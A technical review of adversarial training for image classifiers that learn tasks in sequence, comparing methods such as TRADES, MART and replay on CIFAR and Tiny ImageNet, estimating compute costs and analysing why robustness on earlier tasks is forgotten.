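MART looks like a reasonable default from this table, although the ranking changes between settings. With 500 stored photos on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training scored highest at 19.30 percent, compared with 18.25 percent for MART. Without a buffer, all three methods scored about 16 percent.

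TRADES does better when the network is given the task label. In the task-incremental tests of Mi and colleagues, with 200 stored CIFAR-10 photos, TRADES reached 51.33 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.30 percent for plain adversarial training. With 5,120 stored photos, the figures were 64.36 and 56.59 percent.

In Mi and colleagues' class-incremental test, TRADES with the larger buffer reached a clean accuracy of only 20.36 percent, strangely lower than with a buffer of 200 photos. The same network got 88.48 percent right when it was given the task, so it could still distinguish aeroplanes from cars. It probably gave nearly every photo a label from the last task. Cho and colleagues reached 40.29 percent with a smaller buffer, so the cause may be the training settings rather than TRADES itself. Mi and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers to avoid retuning every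 combination.

### The first proposals

Chou, Huang and Lee (2022), in *Continual Learning with Adversarial Training to Enhance Robustness of Image Recognition Models*, were among the first to combine the two techniques. Mi and colleagues cite the paper as work on adapting to new attacks, a somewhat different problem in which the sequence consists of kinds of attack and the classes can stay the same. *A continual learning framework to train robust image recognition models* (2024) has a similar aim, with small models for devices with little computing power.

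Chen and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn classes in sequence. Their method stores 100 photos per CIFAR-10 class and uses them to find 5,000 similar unlabelled photos per class in a large public collection. The network trains on attacked versions of the new and stored photos. It also learns to match the previous model's outputs on the unlabelled photos under attack, with an optional TRADES term in the loss. Two classifiers share the network's features. One trains on batches with equal numbers of photos from each class and performs better on old classes, while the other trains on random batches and performs better on new ones.

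Chen and colleagues' full method reached 40.15 percent average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.24 points below their joint adversarial training. They were too optimistic in calling this an almost insurmountable milestone, because their joint training result was low. Mi and colleagues later got 50.93 percent from joint adversarial training with the same type of network, the same budget and also 20 steps of PGD.

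Much of the gain came from combining the two classifiers. Without that step, the method scored 23.86 percent. The figures are for PGD attacks. Combining classifiers can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack might have shown a smaller gain.

The main source of unlabelled photos was 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. A search for neighbours of a stored aeroplane photo could therefore return photos very similar to the deleted ones, or even some of the deleted photos themselves. The collection's owners withdrew it in June 2020. With ImageNet photos instead, the clean accuracy of the method's non-adversarial version fell only from 74.37 to 72.57 percent, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Tiny Images.

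Bai and colleagues (2023) described their work as the first on adversarial robustness in continual learning, although Chen and colleagues had published the year before. Their basic version is simpler and needs no outside data. It takes iCaRL and replaces the clean photos with attacked ones in both the classification and distillation losses:

$$L_{\text{RCL}} = L_{\text{ce}}(x_{\text{adv}}) + L_{\text{dis}}(x_{\text{adv}})$$

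The attack raises only the classification loss, whereas Chen and colleagues ran a separate attack to raise the distillation loss.

On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, this version scored 9.99 percent under AutoAttack and 46.67 percent on clean images. Ordinary iCaRL scored 0.00 and 58.31 percent, respectively. When task sizes varied from 5 to 45 classes, the basic procedure scored a similar 9.71 percent under AutoAttack. It therefore gives some robustness across a sequence of tasks but considerably lowers accuracy on clean images. The paper's main proposal adds a way of blending stored and new images to this procedure.

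### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step takes one forward-and-backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another pass to compute the gradient, so ten PGD steps and one update take 11 passes. Bai and colleagues' seven-step version takes 8, and FGSM takes 2.

Learning tasks in sequence saves computation because the network doesn't have to revisit all the old data. If ordinary training on one task takes one unit of computation, learning five equal tasks once each takes 5 units, while retraining on all the data so far after every task takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. For $T$ tasks, retraining takes $(T+1)/2$ times as much computation, or 5.5 times as much for ten tasks.

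Replay uses up part of this saving. The table combines both effects for five CIFAR-10 tasks:

| Procedure | Ordinary training | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task once, no buffer | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| Each task once, 2,000 stored photos pooled | 5.8 | 11.6 | 63.8 |
| Each task once, replay batch as large as the new one | 9 | 18 | 99 |
| Retraining on all data after every task | 15 | 30 | 165 |

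Sequential adversarial training without a buffer takes 55 units of compute, a third as much as repeated adversarial retraining but nearly four times as much as repeated ordinary retraining. If nobody needs the model until all five tasks have arrived, a single round of joint adversarial training takes the same amount of compute and avoids forgetting altogether.

Chen and colleagues' method needs much more computation. Its formula contains four attacks per training step, two on labelled batches and two on unlabelled ones. With ten PGD steps per attack and equal batch sizes, the attacks alone take 40 passes.

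### Measured training times

Mi and colleagues timed adversarial training on one RTX 3090 graphics card, with 200 stored photos and batches of 32. An epoch on one CIFAR-10 task took 350 seconds without replay. Joint training on all five tasks took 1,787 seconds per epoch, 5.1 times as long, close to the fivefold increase expected for five tasks.

Replay raised the time only from 350 to 356 seconds, much less than the table suggests, although the procedure attacks a stored batch along with each new one. This is probably because a batch of 32 small photos doesn't use the GPU's full capacity, so adding more photos to it takes hardly any extra time. With batches large enough to use that capacity, the increase should be closer to what the number of passes implies.

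At 50 epochs per task, training on five tasks with replay takes about 25 hours. Joint adversarial training for the same number of epochs takes about as long, but repeating it after every task would take about 74 hours. These times are for small photos and a small network, and would grow quickly with larger ones.

The choice of loss has a smaller effect on training time. TRADES with replay took 438 seconds per epoch, 23 percent more than plain adversarial training. LBGAT, which also uses an ordinarily trained network as a guide, took 508 seconds.

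### Faster variants

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops attacking a photo as soon as the network misclassifies it. This should save PGD steps, but in tests by Mi and colleagues, FAT took 389 seconds per epoch, 9 percent longer than plain adversarial training. Perhaps each batch still took as many steps as its hardest photo needed, and checking after each step added time. FAT was also less robust in the class-incremental setting. With 5,120 stored photos, it scored 18.91 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 26.69 percent for plain adversarial training.

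FGSM would cut the number of passes from 11 to 2, but Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at a large perturbation budget gave no resistance to PGD. Chen, Bai, Cho and their colleagues trained with seven or ten PGD steps, so their experiments can't show whether FGSM would work better on a sequence of tasks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) added a regularisation term to the loss when training models against a sequence of attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, they report that this improved robust accuracy with little extra training time in tests on three image datasets and more than 100 combinations of attacks. The method reduces the computation needed to update a model when a new kind of attack appears, but adversarial training itself still requires extra computation.

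## Whether robustness on old tasks survives training on new ones

Suppose aeroplanes and cars are the old task and ships and trucks are the new one. Adversarial training could protect the old task, or help the new one, in three different ways:

- The network trained on attacked aeroplanes, and it still resists attacks on aeroplanes after training on attacked ships.
- The network only ever saw clean aeroplanes, and training on attacked ships makes it resist attacks on aeroplanes as well.
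- Training on attacked aeroplanes makes it easier for the network to become robust on ships.

Nearly all experiments on continual learning test whether the network keeps robustness it already had. With the basic procedure, the network mostly doesn't keep it unless it can replay many stored photos.

### Without a buffer

Cho and colleagues ran plain adversarial training on the five CIFAR-10 tasks without storing anything. As reported above, the final average under PGD was 16.30 percent and R-BWT was −72.36. A network that withstood attacks on 81.5 percent of the ships and trucks, the last task, and failed on everything else would have the same average, because 81.5 divided by five is 16.30. The R-BWT would then mean that the first four tasks averaged 72.36 percent when they were new, which is plausible given 81.5 percent on the last.

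The averages alone don't prove this, since 61.5 percent on the last task and 5 percent on each of the others gives the same total. But clean accuracy is consistent with it. If accuracy on the other four tasks were zero, an average of 18.98 percent would mean 94.9 percent on the last, about what one would expect for ships and trucks alone. Cho and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the first task after each later one, though only for CIFAR-100. With most of the methods they tried, clean and robust accuracy on the first ten classes collapsed completely once training moved on.

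These are their results for plain adversarial training in the class-incremental setting, in percent, with R-BWT in points:

| Dataset | Stored photos | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 0 | 18.98 | 16.30 | 16.27 | −72.36 |
| | 500 | 34.71 | 19.80 | 19.30 | −65.81 |
| | 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 | 23.86 | −59.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 0 | 8.14 | 4.82 | 4.73 | −39.54 |
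| | 500 | 12.06 | 5.59 | 5.50 | −35.54 |
| | 2,000 | 19.32 | 7.33 | 7.20 | −29.24 |
| House numbers, 5 tasks | 0 | 19.10 | 10.72 | 6.45 | −73.80 |
| | 500 | 41.03 | 14.30 | 9.91 | −70.13 |
| | 2,000 | 62.76 | 22.54 | 18.62 | −56.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 6.24 | 2.32 | 2.25 | −24.52 |

The CIFAR-100 row without a buffer passes the same check. Ten times 4.82 is 48.2, and the nine earlier tasks lost 39.54 points on average.

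On the house numbers, the last pair of digits, 8 and 9, was apparently harder to defend than the earlier pairs. It reached 53.6 percent (five times 10.72), while the earlier pairs must have averaged at least 73.8 percent when they were new.

The AutoAttack scores for house numbers also look much worse than the PGD scores, but the two are probably averaged differently. The appendix gives one AutoAttack score as 6.38445 percent, which is exactly 1,662 of the 26,032 test photos. So AutoAttack accuracy seems to be a share of all the photos, while the PGD figure gives each task equal weight. Only 12.5 percent of the test photos show an 8 or a 9, and 6.45 out of 12.5 is 52 percent, close to the 53.6 percent under PGD. This would also explain why a network could score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD on this dataset, which looked strange earlier.

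Changing the training loss doesn't help. Without a buffer, R-BWT on CIFAR-10 was −70.45 with TRADES and −73.53 with MART. On CIFAR-100, EWC's final average under PGD was 2.78 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for plain adversarial training, although EWC was the one standard method in the plot that kept some accuracy on the first task. Its R-BWT was only −19.74, largely because its nine earlier tasks had low accuracy under PGD even when they were new. They can have averaged at most 23 percent.

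Mi and colleagues trained their own networks and got results very similar to those of Cho and colleagues. Without a buffer, their final average accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 15.65 percent. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored photos, their accuracy was 18.77 percent on clean images and 7.20 percent under PGD, compared with 19.32 and 7.33 percent for Cho and colleagues. Results in this field often depend on small details of the set-up, so this agreement makes the basic finding fairly reliable.

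### With stored photos

Mi and colleagues trained each network once on clean photos and once on attacked ones. The table shows final averages on the five CIFAR-10 tasks in percent, with the result of ordinary training before the arrow and that of adversarial training after it:

| | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, PGD | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
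| No buffer | 19.66 → 19.34 | 5.17 → 15.65 | 66.84 → 65.33 | 4.44 → 27.71 |
| Replay, 200 photos | 48.80 → 28.18 | 0.27 → 17.86 | 92.89 → 84.49 | 0.01 → 44.30 |
| Replay, 5,120 photos | 83.34 → 61.88 | 0.08 → 27.28 | 96.84 → 91.24 | 0.06 → 56.59 |
| Joint training | 91.81 → 79.33 | 0.00 → 50.93 | 98.17 → 94.80 | 0.00 → 74.63 |

With 200 stored photos, adversarial training raises class-incremental accuracy under attack from 0.27 to 17.86 percent. Adversarial training without a buffer already reaches 15.65 percent, nearly all of it from ships and trucks rather than the old tasks. The 200 photos add only 2.2 points to the average.

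Mi and colleagues don't list final accuracy task by task, but it's possible to estimate it. Assume that the last task ended up as robust as the earlier ones were at their best. Then the average robust accuracy that remains on an earlier task is

$$\text{RA}_{\text{old}} \approx \text{FAA} - \frac{\text{Forgetting}}{T}$$

This holds because the $T$ tasks would all score $\text{RA}_{\text{old}}$ if the last one didn't stand out, and it stands out by exactly the amount the others lost. If the last task was really ten points more robust than assumed, the estimate for five tasks is two points too high. These are the estimates for the first four tasks, in percent under PGD:

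| Stored photos | Class-incremental, at best | Class-incremental, at the end | Task-incremental, at best | Task-incremental, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 2 | 71 | 17 |
| 200 | 74 | 4 | 74 | 37 |
| 5,120 | 61 | 19 | 72 | 53 |

With a buffer of 200 photos, almost no robustness survives on old tasks in the class-incremental setting, and about half survives in the task-incremental setting. With 5,120 photos, a generous buffer equal to a tenth of the training set, roughly a third survives in the first setting and roughly three quarters in the second.

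These estimates are rough, as discussed earlier. In the class-incremental setting, part of the fall comes from the growing number of classes rather than from forgetting. In the task-incremental setting, the attack may have targeted the wrong outputs, so the true figures could be lower.

Replay also preserves clean accuracy much better than robustness. When replaying 5,120 photos in the task-incremental setting, the adversarially trained network lost 2.56 points of clean accuracy and 19.34 points of robust accuracy on earlier tasks. Because it could still classify unaltered photos nearly as well as before, ordinary forgetting can't account for all of the lost robustness.

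A buffer helps less when it has to cover more classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a buffer of 2,000 photos holds ten per class by the end. Robust accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 24.52 points on average, and the final average across all ten tasks was 2.32 percent. The final average would be the same if the last task scored 23.2 percent and the others scored zero, so there's no sign that any robustness survived on the earlier tasks.

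The type of network seems to matter very little. *Supplementary Materials* reports that a vision transformer with 200 stored photos scored 18.05 percent under PGD in the class-incremental setting and 45.19 percent in the task-incremental one, compared with 17.86 and 44.30 percent for the ResNet-18. Using replay, Cho and colleagues got 23.07 percent on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, and 24.23 percent on ResNet-18.

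The replay method matters more, but the two groups got conflicting results with DER++, which adds distillation to replay. With 5,120 photos, Mi and colleagues found it about as robust as plain replay (26.95 percent), with clean accuracy almost 7 points higher. With 2,000 photos, Cho and colleagues got only 27.75 percent clean accuracy and 16.27 percent under PGD, hardly better than with no buffer. Mi and colleagues got 45.43 percent clean accuracy with a tenth as many photos. The training settings probably explain this difference, so neither result is strong evidence about DER++ in general.

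### The cost in clean accuracy

In experiments by Mi and colleagues, adversarial training lowers class-incremental clean accuracy by 12.5 points when the network learns all the tasks jointly. When it learns them in sequence, the drop is 20.6 points with 200 stored photos and 21.5 points with 5,120. The larger buffer raises clean accuracy a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the drop. In the task-incremental setting, the drops are smaller, at 8.4 and 5.6 points for the two buffer sizes, compared with 3.4 for joint training.

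The loss in clean accuracy can be much larger. In the class-incremental setting, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of X-DER with 5,120 stored photos from 69.93 to 34.29 percent, and its accuracy under attack was 19.24 percent. Plain replay did better on both measures.

Much of the extra loss in accuracy comes from forgetting. With 200 stored photos, adversarial training raised clean forgetting from 60.00 to 80.58 points in the class-incremental setting and from 5.00 to 10.23 in the task-incremental one. Mi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training speeds up the forgetting of clean data because attacks on new photos raise the scores of old classes, and training then pushes those scores down harder.

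Their own results without a buffer don't fit that conclusion, because adversarial training slightly reduced clean forgetting, from 96.39 to 91.93 points in the class-incremental setting and from 37.42 to 34.43 in the task-incremental one.

These results don't show that adversarial training protected the old tasks. In the class-incremental setting, both networks forgot those tasks almost completely, and the adversarially trained one was less accurate on them to begin with. In the task-incremental setting, the difference of 3 points is well within the spread between runs, about 7 points for each network. Final clean accuracy was also slightly lower with adversarial training. The claim that adversarial training speeds up forgetting seems right for networks with a buffer. A network without one forgets so much that adversarial training can hardly make it worse.

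### Whether robustness carries over to later tasks

There is good evidence that robustness can carry forward to a new task, although it comes from transfer learning with one source and one target dataset. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on clean CIFAR-10 photos. The network was never trained on attacked CIFAR-10 photos, but it correctly classified 17.70 percent of CIFAR-10 photos under PGD at 8/255. With an ordinarily trained source network, the figure was 0.00 percent.

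The inherited robustness is limited. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 45.84 percent robust accuracy. Clean accuracy after the transfer was 72.05 percent, compared with 83.05 percent from the ordinary source network. But the transfer takes little compute because it doesn't require running attacks on the new task. Shafahi and colleagues also found that when the new task has very few photos per class, frozen robust features give better overall results than adversarial training on those photos.

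Letting the whole network adapt nearly eliminated the robustness. With almost no penalty on changing the features, clean accuracy rose to 89.07 percent and robust accuracy fell to 0.61 percent. A stronger penalty, which kept the features for each photo close to the source network's, raised robust accuracy to 17.61 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 79.35 percent. This penalty is a version of LwF applied to features, so a method against forgetting can preserve some robustness even when all the new training photos are clean.

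Another of their experiments helps locate the robustness in the network. They took a robust CIFAR-10 network, reset its last blocks and retrained those on clean CIFAR-10 photos. Robust accuracy held up when they reset only a few blocks, then dropped suddenly as they reset more. The classes stayed the same, so learning a new task could not have caused the drop. Robustness seems to depend mostly on features in the earlier blocks, which a new output layer can reuse.

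In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) also transferred features from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. They found that features trained against PGD on the source task transferred more easily than those trained against FGSM.

The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes more positive results from fine-tuning. In some cases, a fine-tuned robust network was about as robust on the new task as one trained adversarially from scratch. The amount of fine-tuning could explain the large gap between these results and the 0.61 percent that Shafahi and colleagues got, since changing one penalty raised their figure to as much as 18.62 percent.

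Robust features can also improve clean accuracy on later tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports higher accuracy after fine-tuning with fewer images and epochs.

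It's unclear how much of this applies to a sequence of small tasks. A network probably learns features that are far less general from two classes of CIFAR-10 than from ImageNet. Comparing the network's robust accuracy on the fifth task with that of a fresh network trained only on that task would be a simple way to check. Cho and colleagues and Mi and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Whether robustness carries back to an untreated task

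Suppose a network learned its first tasks from clean photos, and adversarial training starts only with the next task. There doesn't seem to be a well-controlled test of whether the network would become robust on the old tasks too.

In *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2022) used "robustified" CIFAR-10 photos, edited to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relies on. Their networks learned two classes first and then one at a time, with a buffer of 16,000 photos. The network that learned from edited photos did better under attack than those that learned from ordinary photos.

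But they edited the photos of every class, so they had no untreated old task to test. They also computed the attacks on a separate VGG16 network. Such attacks are usually weaker than attacks computed on the network under test, so the results probably overstate its robustness. One of their networks learned each new class from ordinary photos and had edited photos in half of its buffer, but this is the opposite case, in which only the old tasks have edited photos.

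A follow-up, *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2023), has even less bearing on the question. In its title, "robust" describes features that a continual learner with replay relied on. Training on photos edited to bring out those features raised replay's clean accuracy on five CIFAR-10 tasks from 62.18 to 78.29 percent, but the experiments included no adversarial attacks.

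The closest thing to a direct test uses CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. CLIP can sort photos into any list of classes by comparing each photo with a short text for each class, so it can handle many tasks without further training. In the usual experiment, described in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), researchers fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked Tiny ImageNet photos, then attack it on 15 other datasets, which include pets, aircraft, food and medical images. The attack budgets range from 1/255 to 4/255.

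Adversarial training makes CLIP more robust even on datasets that weren't part of that training, according to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. Earlier methods altered each photo to weaken its match with one fixed text, such as "a photo of a dog". The new method instead weakens the photo's average match with several descriptions of the class. Robust accuracy on the 15 other datasets was on average at least 3.85 points higher than with the previous best methods.

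Adversarial training on one dataset can make a model more robust on tasks it learned earlier from clean data. But the CLIP experiments are easier in several ways than training a small network on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. CLIP's text encoder stays fixed, so training on new classes can't overwrite the outputs for old ones, and its features are very general. Tiny ImageNet also shares classes with some of the other datasets, including ImageNet, its source, so adversarial training had already covered some of the test classes. The attack budgets are also at most half the usual 8/255.

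Another result from Shafahi and colleagues makes some backward transfer plausible in small networks. They split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes, trained features adversarially on the first half, and fitted a new output layer on clean photos from the second. Robust accuracy was 15.86 percent on the second half, compared with 25.16 percent when they fitted the output layer to the first half. If the second half were the old task and a buffer still held enough of its photos to refit the output layer, the old task might gain some robustness in the same way. In a real sequence, though, the network would start with fragile features that already work well for the old task, and further training may do little to change them.

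The same split would suit a direct test. A network would learn the first 50 classes from clean photos and then the other 50 from attacked ones. During the second stage it would also replay clean photos of the first 50 classes, because otherwise it would forget them and their robustness couldn't be measured. A control network would do the same with clean photos throughout. The researchers would then attack both networks on the first half, with AutoAttack restricted to those 50 classes. They should include perturbation budgets well below the usual 8/255, because a small gain in robustness might not show up at that level.

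The control network should score close to zero at 8/255, as the undefended networks of Mi and colleagues did. Any clear advantage of the other network would then have to come from adversarial training on the second half.

Two more networks could learn the first half from attacked photos, after which one would learn the second half from clean photos and the other from attacked ones. This would show whether adversarial training on a new task at least slows the loss of robustness on an old one, compared with ordinary training. The baseline experiments of Cho and colleagues and Mi and colleagues can't show that, because they use the same kind of training for every task.

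## Why robustness on old tasks is lost

Ordinary forgetting explains only part of the loss. Researchers have proposed four more specific causes, which overlap and may well act together.

The best evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers weaken the suspected cause and check whether old tasks stay more robust. A correlation is much weaker evidence, because a network that forgets a task changes in many ways at once, and most of those changes will correlate with the loss of robustness.

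### Attacked new photos push old classes down

A classifier turns its logits $h_i$ into probabilities $f_i$ with the softmax function. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$f_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log f_y = -h_y + \log \sum_j e^{h_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $h_i$ is $e^{h_i}$ divided by the sum, which is just $f_i$. The term $-h_y$ contributes $-1$ for the correct class and nothing for the others, so

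$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_y} = f_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = f_i \;\text{ for } i \neq y$$

Training moves against the gradient. It raises the correct class and lowers every other class in proportion to the probability that class currently holds.

Suppose the network is learning deer and dogs, and the four old classes (aeroplane, car, bird and cat) together hold 0.1 probability on a clean deer photo. An attack raises their share to 0.5:

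| | Probability, clean | Push on logits, clean | Probability, attacked | Push on logits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer (correct) | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Dog | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Four old classes together | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Mi and colleagues argue that adversarial training speeds up forgetting because an attacked photo pushes down the old classes' scores five times as hard as a clean one.

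Lowering the aeroplane score on a deer photo is correct in itself. The harm comes from shared weights. The last layer computes the aeroplane score by multiplying the photo's features $\phi(x)$ by a set of aeroplane weights, and the update subtracts a multiple of the deer photo's features from those weights. The aeroplane score on an aeroplane photo then changes by

$$-\eta\, f_{\text{aeroplane}}\; \phi(x_{\text{deer}}) \cdot \phi(x_{\text{aeroplane}})$$

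where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The final features of a ResNet-18 are never negative, so this product can't be negative either, and the aeroplane score falls on real aeroplanes too. An attack that makes the deer look like an aeroplane to the network probably brings the two sets of features closer together, which would make the fall larger still.

The argument has two gaps. First, as noted earlier, an attack may raise the probability of "dog" instead of an old class. Second, Mi and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest early in a task, but it must be small in the very first steps. The network has not yet learned to answer "deer", so it assigns nearly all the probability to the old classes even on clean deer photos. If their total is already 0.95, an attack can add at most 0.05.

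Mi and colleagues found that, during training with 200 stored photos, gradients were consistently larger for attacked photos than for clean ones. This is weak evidence, because any attack that raises the loss tends to enlarge the gradients. The measure also doesn't separate the part of the gradient that lowers the scores of old classes from the part that raises the score of the correct class.

Their intervention is more informative. They adjusted the logits during training so that new photos pushed old classes down less. These are the results on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, using TRADES and 200 stored photos, with forgetting in points and accuracy under PGD in percent:

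| | Clean forgetting | Robust forgetting | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, no adjustment | 77.25 | 64.95 | 15.72 |
| Class-incremental, adjusted | 21.76 | 21.77 | 18.58 |
| Task-incremental, no adjustment | 8.10 | 21.97 | 51.33 |
| Task-incremental, adjusted | 10.86 | 17.60 | 53.64 |

Roughly three quarters of the large fall in class-incremental robust forgetting comes from tasks that were less robust to begin with. By the same estimate as in the previous section, the best robust accuracy on the first four tasks was only about 36 percent instead of 68, so there was less to lose. Robust accuracy on these tasks also ended higher, at about 14 percent instead of 3, which is a real gain and supports the explanation.

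The derivation above applies exactly to plain adversarial training but not to TRADES, whose cross-entropy term uses clean photos. For plain adversarial training, Mi and colleagues report results only for their full method, which also selects the stored photos differently. With 200 stored photos, the method barely reduced robust forgetting, from 69.58 to 67.85 points, but with 5,120 it cut forgetting by about half, from 41.66 to 20.46.

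Clean photos of new classes also push old classes down, and the adjustment weakens that push too, so none of this shows that the attacks are responsible. The preprint by Mi and colleagues describes a more specific comparison, in which attacking only the stored photos reduced the forgetting of clean data, whereas attacking all photos sped it up. The formula predicts this because the model assigns more probability to "deer" when an aeroplane photo is attacked, so training on that photo raises "aeroplane" and lowers "deer" more strongly.

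Another intervention shows that the direct push can't be the only cause of the lost robustness. When Cho and colleagues removed it completely by separating the scores of new and old classes, robust accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 53 points on average.

### When old classes don't compete

In the task-incremental setting, only the difference between the pushes on "aeroplane" and "car" can change the answer for a photo from the first task, because lowering both equally has no effect on it. Suppose the 0.5 probability on the attacked deer photo includes 0.2 for "aeroplane" and 0.1 for "car". The push then lowers "aeroplane" by 0.1 more than "car". On the clean photo, with the same proportions, the difference is 0.02. The attack still makes the difference five times as large, but other deer photos will lower "car" more than "aeroplane", so much of the effect should cancel out.

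Robustness can also be lost indirectly, because errors in the logits travel back through the network and change the features that all tasks share. Attacked photos produce larger errors, so they can disturb the features that separate aeroplanes from cars, even when ship and deer are not possible answers in the test.

Consistent with this, the adjustment by Mi and colleagues reduced robust forgetting by only 4.4 points in the task-incremental setting, and clean forgetting got slightly worse. They suggest this was because the adjustment suppressed future classes too much and used the same value for all classes within a task. A shift that is equal for aeroplanes and cars can't directly affect the choice between them. The push on old classes therefore seems to be a major cause of class-incremental losses but probably only a minor cause of task-incremental ones.

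### Few stored photos and biased attacks

During the last CIFAR-10 task, a buffer of 200 photos holds about 25 for each of the eight old classes, compared with 5,000 per class in the full training set. Mi and colleagues argue that the network overfits these few photos. This biases the gradient that guides the attack, they argue, so the network learns to resist the wrong changes to the images.

To measure this bias, they compared the gradients of a continual learner with those of a network given joint adversarial training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was higher with 5,120 stored photos than with 200, but the chart's scale runs only from 0.10 to 0.40. These values are low but above chance, because two random directions among 3,072 pixel values would typically have a similarity within about 0.02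 of zero.

Mi and colleagues call this bias gradient obfuscation, a term from a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The term usually refers to a defence that makes a network look more robust than it is by hiding useful gradients, for example with randomness or a step that has no derivative.

Mi and colleagues borrow the term "obfuscation" because poor gradients lead to poor attacks in their case too. But the continual learner's gradients are correct for that network, not hidden, and differ only from those of a better-trained one. The bias also harms training and leaves the network less robust, whereas obfuscation in the usual sense mainly distorts tests of robustness.

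If the gradients were hidden in the usual sense, AutoAttack should lower accuracy much more than PGD does. With plain adversarial training and 200 stored photos, class-incremental accuracy was 17.86 percent under PGD and 16.94 percent under AutoAttack, so there is little sign of hidden gradients. The RayS results described earlier were less reassuring for TRADES, but they were inconsistent across buffer sizes.

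The similarity figures show only a correlation, and the chart doesn't include a baseline pair of jointly trained networks with different random starting weights. The gradients of such a pair would also differ somewhat. Low similarity could also result from forgetting. If a network now mistakes aeroplanes for ships, the gradient of its loss on an aeroplane photo will differ from that of a network that still recognises the photo.

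Two interventions give indirect evidence about this cause. In the first, Mi and colleagues filled the buffer with photos that had withstood most steps of the attack. Adding this to the logit adjustment reduced class-incremental robust forgetting from 21.77 to 9.61 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.23 points. But choosing different photos can help for many reasons, so this doesn't test the attack directions themselves.

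Cho and colleagues also argue that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, while a continual learner has very little data from old tasks. They therefore tried stronger data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its photos. When 2,000 stored CIFAR-10 photos were pooled with the new ones, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.86 to 27.54 percent. When stored and new photos had separate loss terms, it fell from 23.85 to 22.50 percent. The two procedures are nearly the same, so it's hard to conclude much from the difference.

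### The loss surface around old photos changes

An adversarially trained network usually has a flat loss surface around its training photos, which means that small changes to the pixels barely change the loss. For a small change $\delta$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{T}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H(x)\,\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ describes the slope, and the Hessian $H$ describes the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If both are small, an attacker can't change the output much within the budget.

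Cho and colleagues measured how much the slope and curvature around old photos change during later training. For $T$ tasks, they define gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF) as

$$\text{GF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j}\big\|\nabla f_T(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\big\|_2$$

$$\text{HF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j}\big\|H_T(x) - H_j(x)\big\|_F$$

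Here $D_j$ contains the test photos of task $j$. The subscript $j$ marks the network just after it learned that task, and $T$ marks the final network. The bars denote the size of the difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

These are the values for the baselines without a buffer, next to their average change in robust accuracy on earlier tasks:

| Method | GF, CIFAR-10 | HF, CIFAR-10 | GF, CIFAR-100 | HF, CIFAR-100 | R-BWT, CIFAR-10 |
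|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 2.184 | 1.832 | 2.475 | −72.36 |
| TRADES | 1.648 | 2.167 | 1.751 | 2.340 | −70.45 |
| MART | 1.603 | 2.409 | 1.732 | 2.421 | −73.53 |
| Three adversarial distillation methods | 1.80 to 1.83 | 2.11 to 2.20 | 1.84 to 1.93 | 1.95 to 2.11 | −72.8 to −71.8 |
| LwF | 1.553 | 2.003 | 1.731 | 2.256 | −72.66 |
| LwF-MC (separate scores for new classes) | 0.994 | 1.204 | 0.895 | 1.052 | −34.05 |
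| EWC | 1.834 | 2.841 | 1.745 | 2.629 | −58.98 |
| SI (a weight penalty similar to EWC) | 1.578 | 2.119 | 1.773 | 2.342 | −67.78 |

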